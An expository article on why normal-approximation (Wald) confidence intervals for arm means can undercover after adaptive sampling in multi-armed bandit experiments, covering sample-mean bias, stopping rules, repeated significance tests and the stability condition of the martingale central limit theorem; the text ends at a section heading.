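# Wald confidence intervals for arm means after adaptive sampling in bandits: why normal approximations undercover

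## Bandit experiments and the Wald interval

A multi-armed bandit experiment samples several options, one observation at a time, and uses the results so far to decide which option to sample next. Statisticians call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines. An arm may be a drug, an advertisement or a kind of phone reminder. The reward is the number the experimenter records after using an arm, which may represent a recovery, a click or a count of steps. The pathologist William R. Thompson proposed such a scheme in 1933, and the statistician Herbert Robbins restated the problem in 1952.

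Experimenters usually adapt their sampling to get better results while the experiment runs, but they often also want to report afterwards how good each arm is, with a margin of error. The standard tool is the Wald interval, which is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It contains the true mean in about 95% of experiments when the sample is large and its size does not depend on the data. In a bandit experiment, earlier outcomes affect how many times each arm is sampled, so the interval can miss the true mean more than 5% of the time.

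Much of the demand for such intervals comes from medicine. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, searched the health literature from 2010 to October 2025 and found 36 studies of inference after such experiments. Thirty-three concerned clinical trials or dose-response settings, though only five described an actual trial or a deployed system. Online businesses also need these intervals. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give the example of a company that runs a bandit over many web advertisements to collect clicks and later wants to know how effective each one is.

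One example from digital health is HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that sends people suggestions to be physically active. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes its four trials since 2015 and its algorithm, which sets the probability of sending a suggestion at each decision point. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the second and third versions aimed both to benefit current participants and to allow causal inference afterwards. HeartSteps is a contextual bandit, so its choices, unlike those in the basic model, also depend on circumstances such as the weather and the time of day.

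### The K-armed bandit

A bandit has K arms. The rewards of arm a are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ_a, the arm mean, and variance σ_a². In each round t = 1, 2, …, T, the algorithm picks an arm based on the earlier picks and rewards, and possibly its own random numbers, and the experimenter observes one reward from that arm. Here the experimenter fixes the total number of rounds T, called the horizon, in advance. Stopping early because the results look good is a separate source of error. The pull count N_a is the number of rounds in which the algorithm picks arm a, and the sample mean μ̂_a is the average of the N_a rewards from that arm. After round t, the same quantities are written N_a(t) and μ̂_a(t).

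Let μ_max be the highest arm mean. The gap of arm a is Δ_a = μ_max − μ_a, and two or more arms with gap zero are tied arms. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always sampling the best arm:

regret = T μ_max − Σ_a μ_a E[N_a] = Σ_a Δ_a E[N_a].

The second equality holds because the expected pull counts also add up to T. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 12% and 10% and the horizon is 10,000. An even split shows the worse one 5,000 times and loses 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 clicks on average. A bandit algorithm tries to lose fewer clicks, which it can only do by adjusting the split in response to the clicks it has seen. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for broad families of reward distributions, the regret of any uniformly good algorithm must grow at least logarithmically with the horizon.

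### Three sampling rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest common algorithm. With probability 1 − ε it pulls the arm with the highest sample mean so far, and with probability ε it pulls an arm uniformly at random. The current leader has sampling probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other arm has ε/K. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the leader is sampled with probability 95% and the other arm with probability 5%. If ε is constant, the algorithm pulls inferior arms in a constant share of rounds, so regret grows linearly with the horizon. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks like 1/t, although their version requires a lower bound on the smallest nonzero gap as an input.

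The same article introduced UCB1, the standard upper confidence bound algorithm, for rewards between 0 and 1. After pulling each arm once, it picks in round t the arm with the largest value of

μ̂_a(t−1) + √(2 ln t / N_a(t−1)).

The square root is the exploration bonus. In round 10,000 it is about 0.43 for an arm with 100 pulls and about 0.06 for an arm with 5,000, so UCB1 can choose an arm with few pulls despite its lower sample mean. Auer and colleagues showed that UCB1 pulls an inferior arm at most about 8 ln T / Δ_a² times on average, plus a small constant. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and a horizon of 10,000, the worse arm gets at most roughly 820 pulls on average. UCB1 uses no random numbers, so the past determines the next arm. Some papers use ln T in place of ln t, including *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025).

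Thompson sampling starts from a prior distribution for each arm mean and updates it as rewards come in. In every round it draws one random value per arm from the current distributions and pulls the arm with the largest draw. In the Gaussian version that Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, analyses, the draw for arm a is

m_a + σ Z_a / √(N_a(t−1) + 1),

where Z_a is a fresh standard normal number, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and m_a is the arm's total reward so far divided by N_a(t−1) + 1. The extra 1 amounts to giving each arm one imaginary reward of zero at the start. With two arms the sampling probability has a closed form, since the difference of two normal draws is normal. If σ = 1, both arms have 49 pulls, and m_1 = 0.5 while m_2 = 0.3, the difference has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, and the algorithm pulls arm 1 with probability Φ(1), about 84%.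 (Φ is the standard normal distribution function.)

### The interval for a fixed sample size

Set the algorithms aside and take n independent rewards X_1, …, X_n from one arm with mean μ and finite variance σ², where the experimenter chose n before seeing any of them. Let X̄_n be their average. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of

√n (X̄_n − μ) / σ

approaches the standard normal distribution as n grows. The sample standard deviation s converges to σ, so the limit stays the same with s in the denominator. A standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95, hence

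P( −1.96 ≤ √n (X̄_n − μ) / s ≤ 1.96 ) ≈ 0.95.

Solving the two inequalities for μ gives the Wald interval, X̄_n ± 1.96 s/√n, where s/√n is the estimated standard error. Suppose an experimenter decides to show an advertisement to 400 people and 48 of them click. The sample mean is 0.12, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.0162, and the interval runs from 0.088 to 0.152.

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true value. A stated coverage of 95% means that the interval would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment, not that the particular interval from 0.088 to 0.152 contains it with 95% probability. In a bandit experiment, each repetition includes the algorithm's choices, so the pull counts vary. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, call this marginal inference and distinguish it from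 the stricter requirement that coverage hold conditionally, for instance given the sampling probabilities that actually occurred. An interval undercovers if its coverage is below the stated level.

Researchers usually estimate coverage by simulation, where they know the true mean. With 5,000 simulated experiments, an estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a drop to 93% is clearly visible. Song and colleagues judged coverage relevant to 12 of their 36 health studies but found a numerical evaluation in only five.

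The standardized error of arm a's sample mean is √N_a (μ̂_a − μ_a) / s_a, where s_a is the sample standard deviation of the arm's rewards. Theoretical work often uses the true σ_a instead, as *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) does. The Wald interval contains μ_a exactly when the standardized error lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so its coverage is 95% only if this happens 95% of the time.

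The Wald interval can fail for reasons unrelated to bandits. If the true click rate is 1/n, a fixed sample of n people produces no clicks about 37% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true rate. Larger samples fix this for any given click rate, but they don't always fix the undercoverage that adaptive sampling causes, which arises even when every reward is exactly normal.

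### What adaptive sampling changes

After a bandit experiment, an analyst computes the Wald interval for arm a using the usual formula with N_a in place of n, but the justification for that formula no longer holds.

To see why, we can model each arm's rewards as an endless list of independent draws X_{a,1}, X_{a,2}, and so on, fixed before the experiment begins. Each time the algorithm pulls arm a, the experimenter reads the next entry on that arm's list. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) uses this model and notes that it is statistically indistinguishable from drawing a fresh reward in every round. The algorithm determines how many entries the experimenter reads from each list but cannot change the entries themselves. At the horizon, μ̂_a is the average of the first N_a entries on list a.

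If the experimenter fixes n beforehand, the first n entries on an arm's list are independent draws, and the central limit theorem applies to their average. The pull count N_a, however, depends on the rewards in the lists. Under UCB1 it depends only on the lists, while under epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling it also depends on the algorithm's random numbers. If the third entry on an arm's list changes from a low reward to a high one, the algorithm may read much further down that list. Shin and colleagues show that for all three algorithms, raising an entry while keeping everything else the same never lowers that arm's pull count.

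So the step that breaks is the substitution of N_a for n. Given that N_a = n, the n rewards in hand no longer behave like n independent draws from the arm, because those very rewards helped to make N_a equal to n. The smallest example has two arms and three rounds: pull each arm once, then pull again whichever gave the higher reward. If arm 1 ends with a single pull, its only reward was the lower of the two. With standard normal rewards on both arms, that reward has an average of −0.56, while a single reward planned in advance would average 0. (Over all repetitions together, this kind of dependence typically leaves the sample mean too low.)

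Randomness in N_a does not by itself make the Wald interval undercover. Shin and colleagues mention a rule that is random but not adaptive. With probability one half it picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the most pulls so far. With two arms, the one that takes a lasting lead gets about three quarters of the rounds, and chance decides which one that is, so N_1 can end up near either one quarter or three quarters of the total. But the rule ignores the rewards, so given N_1 = n, the rewards from arm 1 are still n independent draws, and the Wald interval works as usual.

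Hadad and colleagues describe a two-stage trial of two arms with identical reward distributions. For the first T/2 rounds, each arm is sampled with probability 50%. For the rest, the arm with the higher sample mean at half-time is sampled with probability 90%. N_1 again ends up near one of two very different values, 0.7T or 0.3T, but this time the first-half rewards determine which, and those rewards are also part of the average that the analyst reports. This dependence does not weaken as T grows.

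A longer horizon does help under other sampling rules. The normal limit still holds under adaptive sampling if each arm's pull count, divided by some non-random sequence that tends to infinity, converges to 1 in probability. Lai and Wei introduced this property in 1982 and called it stability.

### Which mean the interval is for

People who ask for "a confidence interval from the bandit data" may want to estimate different quantities, and a method that works for one can fail for another.

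The simplest target is the mean μ_a of an arm specified before the experiment, such as the new drug. Unless qualified, "Wald interval" will mean the interval for this target.

Trial statisticians often want to estimate the difference between two arm means, μ_a − μ_b, which is the effect of one treatment relative to another. The Wald interval for this difference is μ̂_a − μ̂_b ± 1.96 √(s_a²/N_a + s_b²/N_b). Adding the two variances assumes that the sample means are independent, which is true with fixed sample sizes but generally false under adaptive sampling, because a run of high rewards on arm a leaves fewer rounds for arm b. The interval for the difference can therefore have different coverage from the intervals for the individual means.

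Others want the average reward the algorithm would earn on a new run. This average depends on both the algorithm and the arms. Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru (2026) construct separate intervals for it in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*.

The mean of whichever arm looks best at the end is the target most easily mistaken for μ_a. This target depends on the data, so the Wald interval can fail even without adaptive sampling. Suppose ten arms all have standard normal rewards, so every mean is 0, and each arm is observed once. For any arm named beforehand, the reward plus or minus 1.96 covers 0 with probability 95%. For the arm with the largest reward, it covers 0 only if that reward is between −1.96 and 1.96. The probability of this is almost exactly the probability that all ten rewards are below 1.96, which is 0.975 to the tenth power, or 78%. The largest reward is too high by about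 1.5 on average. In a bandit experiment, picking the best-looking arm adds this upward error to the downward error from adaptive sampling, and Shin and colleagues show that the net error can have either sign.

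## How a data-dependent sample size biases a sample mean

Suppose an arm has mean 10 and its first ten rewards average either 9 or 11, with equal probability. If they average 11, the algorithm collects 90 more rewards from the arm, which have an expected average of 10, so the final sample mean is about 10.1. If they average 9, the algorithm moves to another arm and never returns, so the sample mean stays at 9. Over many repetitions, the sample mean therefore averages 9.55, below the arm's true mean of 10. The bias is negative because the algorithm collects further rewards, which pull the sample mean back toward 10, only when the early average is high.

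The shortfall disappears if we pool the repetitions. The lucky case yields a total of 1,010 from 100 pulls and the unlucky case 90 from 10 pulls, and 1,100 divided by 110 is exactly 10. The same holds for any sampling rule, because each reward has expected value μ_a at the moment the algorithm decides to draw it. Hence

E[N_a μ̂_a] = μ_a E[N_a].

Subtracting E[N_a] E[μ̂_a] from both sides and dividing by E[N_a] gives a formula for the bias:

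E[μ̂_a] − μ_a = −Cov(μ̂_a, N_a) / E[N_a].

Bowden and Trippa derived a similar expression in 2017 for a fixed horizon, and Shin and colleagues extended it to experiments that stop at a data-dependent time. The bias is negative whenever the sample mean and the pull count are positively correlated. In the example, the covariance is 24.75 and the expected pull count is 55, so the bias is −0.45, as before.

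### When the bias is negative

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the expected sample mean of every arm a is at most its true mean μ_a at every fixed horizon if the algorithm meets two conditions. The first, Exploit, requires that if the algorithm would pick arm a at some sample mean, it would also pick it at any higher one, with the other arms' data, the algorithm's random numbers and the number of pulls of arm a held fixed. The second, independence of irrelevant options, requires that when the algorithm does not pick arm a, the rewards of arm a have no influence on which other arm it picks. The expected sample mean equals μ_a only if the arm's pull count does not depend on the arm's own rewards. The rewards need only have finite means, and with two arms Exploit alone is sufficient.

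Epsilon-greedy (including greedy, where ε = 0) and common forms of Thompson sampling meet both conditions. So does lil' UCB, an upper confidence bound algorithm whose exploration bonus comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. Shin and colleagues later got the same result under the weaker condition that a higher reward from an arm never lowers the number of times that arm is pulled.

The size of the bias is harder to predict than its sign. Nie and colleagues work out the earlier three-round example, in which the better of two arms gets the third pull, for rewards of 0 or 1 and with ties going to arm 1. The biases are

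arm 1: −½ μ_1 (1 − μ_1) μ_2,  arm 2: −½ μ_2 (1 − μ_2)(1 − μ_1).

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the sample mean underestimates the true rate by an average of 0.036 for arm 1 and only 0.008 for arm 2, so the better arm can have the larger bias.

In short experiments, the bias can be a sizeable fraction of the rewards' standard deviation. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms for 8 or 16 rounds and five arms for 20 or 40, with normal rewards of standard deviation 1. The bias ranged from −0.25 to −0.37 under the greedy, epsilon-greedy and lil' UCB algorithms. At 1,000 rounds, greedy still had a bias of about −0.2, because it may never return to an arm whose early rewards were low. Epsilon-greedy keeps returning to such arms, and its bias was close to zero at long horizons. Under lil' UCB, the bias in the best arm's sample mean vanished quickly, but the sample means of inferior arms could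 stay biased.

They also counted how often at least three of five sample means were too low after 100 rounds. This happened 59% of the time under epsilon-greedy and 74% under lil' UCB, with greedy and Thompson sampling in between. It would happen half the time if each mean were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others.

They attribute the differences in bias between arms to competition. An arm's bias is large when a small change in its sample mean changes how often the algorithm will pull it. If another arm is far ahead, one more good or bad reward makes little difference. If two arms are very close, a single bad reward also has little effect, because the algorithm soon pulls that arm again. This hypothesis fits their simulations, but it is not a theorem.

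Removing the bias can increase the estimate's mean squared error. Nie and colleagues tried taking two rewards at every pull, showing one to the algorithm and keeping the other for the estimate. The held-out average is unbiased, but for the same total number of rewards, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary sample mean in the short experiments. Weighting rewards by inverse sampling probabilities did worse, with two to four times the error. A third method maximizes the likelihood of the rewards given the sequence of arms picked. It left 2% to 18% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error, but the experimenter has to know the algorithm and add random noise to its scores during the experiment.

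### Stopping early and picking a winner

A data-dependent sample size can also push the sample mean up. Suppose we sample a single arm that pays 0 or 1 and stop at the first success. The sample mean is then one divided by the number of pulls, and its expected value is μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true success rate. If μ is 10%, the expected sample mean is 25.6%. An early success ends the sampling before later pulls can lower the mean, while early failures lead to more pulls, which can raise it. The covariance between the sample mean and the number of pulls is negative, which makes the bias positive.

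Shin and colleagues call a stopping rule optimistic if raising any reward never delays stopping. They prove that such a rule biases the sample mean upward when the rewards don't affect which arm is sampled or which arm's mean is reported. They also simulated a test that alternates between two arms and stops once arm 1 is convincingly ahead. A high reward on arm 1 moves the test closer to stopping and a high reward on arm 2 moves it further away, so on average arm 1's sample mean was too high and arm 2's was too low, even when the two arms were identical.

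Picking the best-looking arm adds the upward error described earlier. When lil' UCB is used for its original purpose, finding the best arm, the sampling, stopping and choice of arm all depend on the rewards. The algorithm stops when one arm has more pulls than a set multiple of all the others' combined, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues proved that the net bias of the reported arm's sample mean is upward for any number of arms and any reward distributions with finite means. Raising one of an arm's rewards makes the algorithm more likely to report that arm, and to do so after fewer pulls. In simulations with three arms, the upward bias grew with the gaps between the arms' true means, since easier problems ended after fewer pulls. The same sampling rule run to a fixed horizon biases the sample mean of every prespecified arm downward, so an analyst has to know how the experiment ended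 before guessing the direction of the error.

### Two equal arms and two batches

Such a bias does not always reduce coverage. For example, suppose two arms have the same mean and normal rewards with a known standard deviation σ. The experimenter takes n rewards from each arm, then takes a second batch, much larger than n, entirely from the arm with the higher average. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be the standardized errors of the two averages after the first batch. They are independent standard normal variables and, since the means are equal, arm 1 leads exactly when Z_1 > Z_2.

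If arm 1 leads, the second batch swamps the first, and its final standardized error is practically a fresh standard normal number. If it trails, its standardized error stays at Z_1, which is then the smaller of two independent standard normals and has expected value −1/√π. Each case has probability one half, so the average is

½ · 0 + ½ · (−1/√π) = −1/(2√π) ≈ −0.28.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the sample mean. A leading arm's sample mean is more than 1.645 standard errors below the true mean with probability 5%, and more than 1.645 above it with probability 5%. A trailing arm's sample mean is that far below unless both Z_1 and Z_2 are above −1.645, so the probability is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. It is that far above only if both are above 1.645, which has probability 0.05² = 0.25%. Averaging the two cases gives 7.375% for the lower tail and 2.625% for the upper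 tail. These add up to 10%, so the interval covers exactly 90%.

This follows from symmetry. Multiplying Z_1 and Z_2 by −1 leaves their joint distribution and |Z_1| unchanged, but if arm 1 trailed before, it now leads. So |Z_1| has the same distribution when arm 1 trails as when it leads. The two cases are equally likely and together make up the ordinary distribution of |Z_1|, so |Z_1| has that distribution in each case. A trailing arm's error is negative too often, but its size has the same distribution as that of an ordinary normal error, and whether a two-sided interval covers the true mean depends only on the size.

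The proof works for a second batch of any size if we also flip the signs of the second-batch errors, so it applies to the two-stage trial that Hadad and colleagues describe, in which the half-time leader gets 90% of the remaining rounds. Bibaut and Kallus give a non-normal limiting distribution for the standardized error in designs of this kind. With tied arms and normal rewards, the two-sided Wald interval still has its stated coverage.

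The bias affects one-sided tests more than two-sided intervals. A test at the 5% level of whether the arm mean lies below its true value wrongly concludes that it does 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern under UCB1 with normal rewards and tied arms, where the bias shrinks only slowly with the horizon. With three tied arms and 1,000 rounds, their leading-order formula gives an error rate of 6.8% for such a test. In a two-sided interval, the excess error in one tail and the deficit in the other cancel to first order.

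In the two-batch design, the average error also depends on how the arm being estimated is chosen. If the second batch has only n rewards, the standardized error averages −0.08 for an arm named beforehand and +0.40 for whichever arm won the first batch.

### Dropping an arm only when it is far behind

Under a different rule, the experimenter drops an arm only if its average trails the other arm's by more than one standard deviation of the difference between the two averages, which is σ√(2/n). Every arm that survives gets a large second batch, so both arms get one if neither trails by that much.

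Let D = (Z_2 − Z_1)/√2, which is standard normal. The experimenter drops arm 1 when D > 1, and this has probability 15.9%. Given D = d, the first-batch error Z_1 is normal with mean −d/√2 and variance ½. Integrating over d > 1 shows that |Z_1| exceeds 1.96 in 12.7% of the experiments in which the experimenter drops the arm, so the 95% interval covers about 87% there. In the other 84.1% of experiments the large second batch restores the usual 5% error. Overall the interval misses with probability

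0.159 × 12.7% + 0.841 × 5% ≈ 6.2%,

and covers about 93.8%.

| Rule after the first batch | Average standardized error | Below −1.96 | Above 1.96 | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms always continue | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95.0% |
| Only the leader continues | −0.28 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Drop an arm more than 1 standard deviation behind | −0.17 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 93.8% |
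| Drop an arm more than 2 standard deviations behind | −0.04 | 3.2% | 2.4% | 94.3% |

Continuing only the leading arm produces the largest bias, but the intervals still have exactly nominal coverage because the errors that become permanent are typical in size. Stricter rules for dropping an arm produce less bias but fall short of nominal coverage. Under these rules, an arm's error becomes permanent mainly when it is large, while the second batch replaces the moderate errors that would have balanced it. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the experimenter drops a given arm in only 2.3% of experiments, but the arm's interval covers the true mean in just 65% of those. Overall coverage is lowest when the threshold is slightly above one standard deviation, where it is still about 93.8%.

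Coverage under the leader-only rule is exact only because the arms are tied. Suppose instead that arm 1's true mean is higher by one standard deviation of the difference between the first-batch means. Arm 1 then loses the first batch only if that difference falls more than one standard deviation below its expected value, which is the event D > 1 again, so its interval covers 93.8% of the time. The worse arm's interval covers 96.2% of the time, because that arm usually stops after an ordinary first batch and rarely after an extreme one. A second adaptive decision can also break the symmetry, even between tied arms.

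Undercoverage can also occur without bias. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, describe a rule for two standard normal arms. The experimenter pulls arm 1 once. If that reward is extreme in either direction, all later pulls go to arm 2, and otherwise they all go to arm 1. Flipping the signs of arm 1's rewards leaves the rule unchanged, so its sample mean is as likely to be too high as too low and has no bias. With a cutoff of 1.96, arm 1 is never pulled again in 5% of experiments, and its 95% interval, with σ known, always misses the true mean. In the other 95%, arm 1 is pulled many more times and coverage is close to the usual 95%. Overall coverage is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, about 90%, at any long horizon. Shin and colleagues use the example to show that a sample mean need not converge to the arm mean even when the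 expected pull count tends to infinity. It does converge if the pull count tends to infinity in probability.

### Repeated significance tests

A sensible bandit algorithm doesn't stop sampling an arm because its results are too good, but clinical trials do stop when a difference looks extreme in either direction. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how likely an experimenter who tests repeatedly as data accumulate is to find a "significant" result at some point. They considered binomial, normal and exponential observations.

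*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for two equally good treatments with normal responses, tested at the 5% level at equally spaced points. The last column shows the stricter level at each test that brings the overall error rate back to 5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one significant result | Level per test for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
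| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 50 | 32% | not given |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

The chance of a false positive rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. It is lower for binary outcomes than for normal ones. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces the 1969 results for matched pairs, in which the chance after 100 tests is 22.7% for binary outcomes and 37.4% for normal ones. Small binary samples often have no possible result close to the 5% boundary, so the true error rate of each early test is below 5%.

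These error rates also determine coverage. Suppose the experimenter stops at the first significant difference, or at the last planned test if there is none, and then reports the Wald interval for the difference. If the treatments are equal, the interval contains the true difference of zero only when no test was significant. Coverage is therefore 81% with ten tests and 63% with 100, instead of the nominal 95%. The estimated difference is still unbiased, because the stopping rule treats both directions alike.

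Pocock applied the correction to a lymphoma trial comparing two drug combinations. With five planned analyses, a difference counts as significant at any one of them only if its P value is below 0.0158. At the last analysis, 23 of 67 patients had responded on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. This difference would be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the stricter threshold, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive. To use the correction, the experimenter must fix the number of tests in advance. In a survey of cancer trials that Pocock reports in the same article, researchers had analysed results during 33 of 40 trials, and 22 of the 38 trials with an answer to a further question had no stopping rule.

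A bandit algorithm that drops arms is like a one-sided version of such a trial, since only bad results end the sampling. Suppose it compares an arm with a standard treatment whose known mean happens to equal the arm's. It checks at ten equally spaced times and permanently drops the arm if the arm's 95% interval lies entirely below that mean. The chance of wrongly dropping the arm is about half of 19.4%, or 9.7%, and the interval misses the true mean every time this happens. In roughly another 2.5% of experiments, the final interval lies entirely above the true mean. Coverage is therefore about 88%, and it falls to about 79% with 100 checks.

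## What the central limit theorem requires of the pull counts

A martingale version of the central limit theorem can cover an arm's sample mean after adaptive sampling, although the ordinary version does not. Instead of independence, the martingale version requires that the arm's pull count not vary too much between repetitions of the experiment.

### An arm's errors as a martingale

Let A_t be the arm that the algorithm picks in round t and R_t the reward. The error that round t contributes to arm a is

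D_t = R_t − μ_a if A_t = a, and D_t = 0 otherwise.

The error of the sample mean is μ̂_a − μ_a = S_a / N_a, where S_a = D_1 + … + D_T is the total error.

These terms depend on one another. A few low early rewards may cause the algorithm to stop pulling the arm, which makes all later terms zero. But the algorithm chooses an arm before the reward is observed, so each D_t has expected value zero given everything that happened up to that choice. A running sum with this property is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the past, is its current value. For example, a gambler's winnings in a fair game are a martingale, even if the gambler changes the stakes in response to earlier wins and losses.

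The martingale central limit theorem applies to a sum of terms d_1, …, d_T that have expected value zero given the past. As T grows, the sum approaches a standard normal distribution under two conditions:

- **No term dominates.** For every ε > 0, the sum of E[d_t² 1{|d_t| > ε} | past] converges to 0 in probability.
- **The variance settles.** The sum of the conditional variances Var(d_t | past) converges to 1 in probability.

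In a martingale, the summed conditional variance can differ from one repetition of the experiment to the next, and the central limit theorem requires this variation to become negligible as the sample grows. Independent terms meet this requirement automatically because their summed variance is a fixed number.

To apply the theorem to arm a, choose a non-random reference count n_a that tends to infinity with the horizon, and let d_t = D_t / (σ_a √n_a). This term has conditional variance 1/n_a in every round in which the algorithm pulls arm a, and zero in every other round. The conditional variances therefore add up to

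N_a / n_a.

The variance condition therefore holds exactly when this ratio converges to 1 in probability, which is Lai and Wei's stability condition. The condition that no single term dominates then adds almost no further restriction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no term is larger than 1/(σ_a √n_a), which tends to zero. For a fixed reward distribution that is unbounded but has finite variance, rewards large enough to make a term dominate contribute a share of the variance that tends to zero.

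The reference count can grow much more slowly than the horizon. Under UCB1, an inferior arm's count is close to a multiple of ln T, so the arm can be stable even though its share of the rounds shrinks to zero. If all K arms have the same reward distribution, the only possible reference count is T/K, as Praharaj and Khamaru show for upper confidence bound rules. Papers such as *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) call an algorithm stable if every arm is. Thompson sampling is not stable when arms are tied, and neither is MOSS, a variant of UCB1 with a smaller exploration bonus.

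### From the martingale to the Wald interval

The standardized error of arm a is a product of three factors:

√N_a (μ̂_a − μ_a) / s_a = [S_a / (σ_a √n_a)] × √(n_a / N_a) × (σ_a / s_a).

If the arm is stable, the first factor has a standard normal limit by the martingale central limit theorem. The second converges to 1 by the definition of stability, and the third converges to 1 because the sample standard deviation approaches the true one as the arm collects more rewards. By Slutsky's theorem, multiplying by factors that converge to 1 does not change the limit, so the standardized error is approximately standard normal at long horizons and the coverage of the Wald interval tends to 95%.

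If every arm is stable, the standardized errors of all K arms also become independent in the limit. Only one arm receives a reward in each round, so the error terms of different arms never overlap, and any weighted sum of the arms' errors is again a martingale whose variance converges. This independence justifies adding the two arms' variances in the Wald interval for a difference μ_a − μ_b. A run of high rewards on one arm still takes rounds away from the other, but the effect becomes negligible relative to the other arm's pull count.

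Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, studied the more general case of regressions whose inputs may depend on earlier outcomes, with applications to the control of dynamic systems. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*. If X is the matrix of inputs, the square root of XᵀX must approach a non-random matrix in relative terms, and no single input may dominate. In a bandit, each input only records which arm the algorithm picked, so XᵀX is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the pull counts.

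The same failure can occur when no algorithm chooses the samples. Deshpande and colleagues simulated the least squares estimate of β in a time series where each value is β times the previous one plus fresh noise. The standardized errors looked normal for β = 0.02 but clearly did not for β = 1, where the noise accumulates and the sum of the squared values stays random however long the series runs.

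Stability also allows narrower intervals in contextual bandits with linear rewards. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), an interval valid under every adaptive sampling rule must be wider than the Wald interval by a factor of order √(d log T), where d is the number of coefficients. If the algorithm is stable, the ordinary Wald interval is valid without this widening.

### Anscombe's theorem

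The result for a single arm mean has an older and shorter proof. In 1952 Frank Anscombe showed that the average of the first N draws in an independent sequence has the usual normal limit if N meets the condition that stability imposes on a pull count. Here N is random and may depend on the draws.

Suppose N is within 1% of a fixed number n. The sums of the first N and the first n errors then differ by at most n/100 terms, and the standard deviation of a sum of n/100 errors is a tenth of that of a sum of n errors. Kolmogorov's maximal inequality bounds the difference across the whole window, so even an algorithm that picked N with hindsight to maximize the difference could not make it much larger than this. The standardized error at N is therefore close to the one at n, which is approximately normal. Later theorems of this type, such as those of Berti, Crimaldi and colleagues, include conditions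 tailored to the particular sequence of random sample sizes.

The same calculation suggests why the normal approximation can be slow to become accurate. A 1% deviation in the pull count can move the standardized error by about 0.1, and a 4% deviation by about 0.2. Deshpande and colleagues note that under algorithms with the lowest possible regret, an inferior arm's count grows like log T and the error of the approximation shrinks only at the rate 1/√(log T), which is 0.33 at a horizon of 10,000 and 0.23 at a horizon of 100 million. Intervals from an algorithm that is stable in theory can therefore still undercover in any experiment of realistic length.

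### When the pull count stays random

If N_a / n_a does not converge to 1 but remains random at every horizon, the effect on the interval depends on whether the count is related to the arm's own errors.

If the pull count is independent of the rewards, the interval remains valid. One rule described earlier ignores the rewards and randomly gives each of two arms about one quarter or three quarters of the rounds. If we use T/2 as the reference count, the scaled sum S_1 / (σ_1 √(T/2)) has variance 0.5 in half of the repetitions and 1.5 in the other half. This mixture isn't normal, and it falls outside ±1.96 with probability 5.8%. But the Wald interval uses the actual count, dividing S_1 by σ_1 √N_1, so the variance is 1 in both cases and the error rate returns to 5%.

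If the pull count N_a depends on the arm's errors, dividing their sum by √N_a may not give an approximately standard normal variable. Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a sum of many small independent errors, can illustrate this. It starts at 0, and its value B(s) at a fixed time s is normal with mean 0 and variance s. Time corresponds to the pull count and B(s) to the total error. The standardized error then corresponds to B(s)/√s, which is standard normal at any fixed time s > 0.

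If we stop the path at the first time τ when it reaches 1, then B(τ) = 1 and the standardized error is 1/√τ, which is always positive. By the reflection principle, the probability that the path reaches 1 by time s equals the probability that a standard normal variable Z exceeds 1/√s in absolute value, so 1/√τ has exactly the same distribution as |Z|. The two-sided 95% interval therefore still covers the true mean 95% of the time, but whenever it misses, it lies entirely above the true mean. Conversely, if an algorithm drops an arm once its total falls a certain amount below expectation, the sample mean is too low whenever the arm is dropped.

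Coverage falls if the path stops when it first reaches either 1 or −1. The standardized error then exceeds 1.96 in absolute value whenever the path stops before time 1/1.96², or about 0.26. The path has a 5% chance of reaching each level that early and almost never reaches both, so the interval covers the true mean 90% of the time.

### Whether stability is necessary

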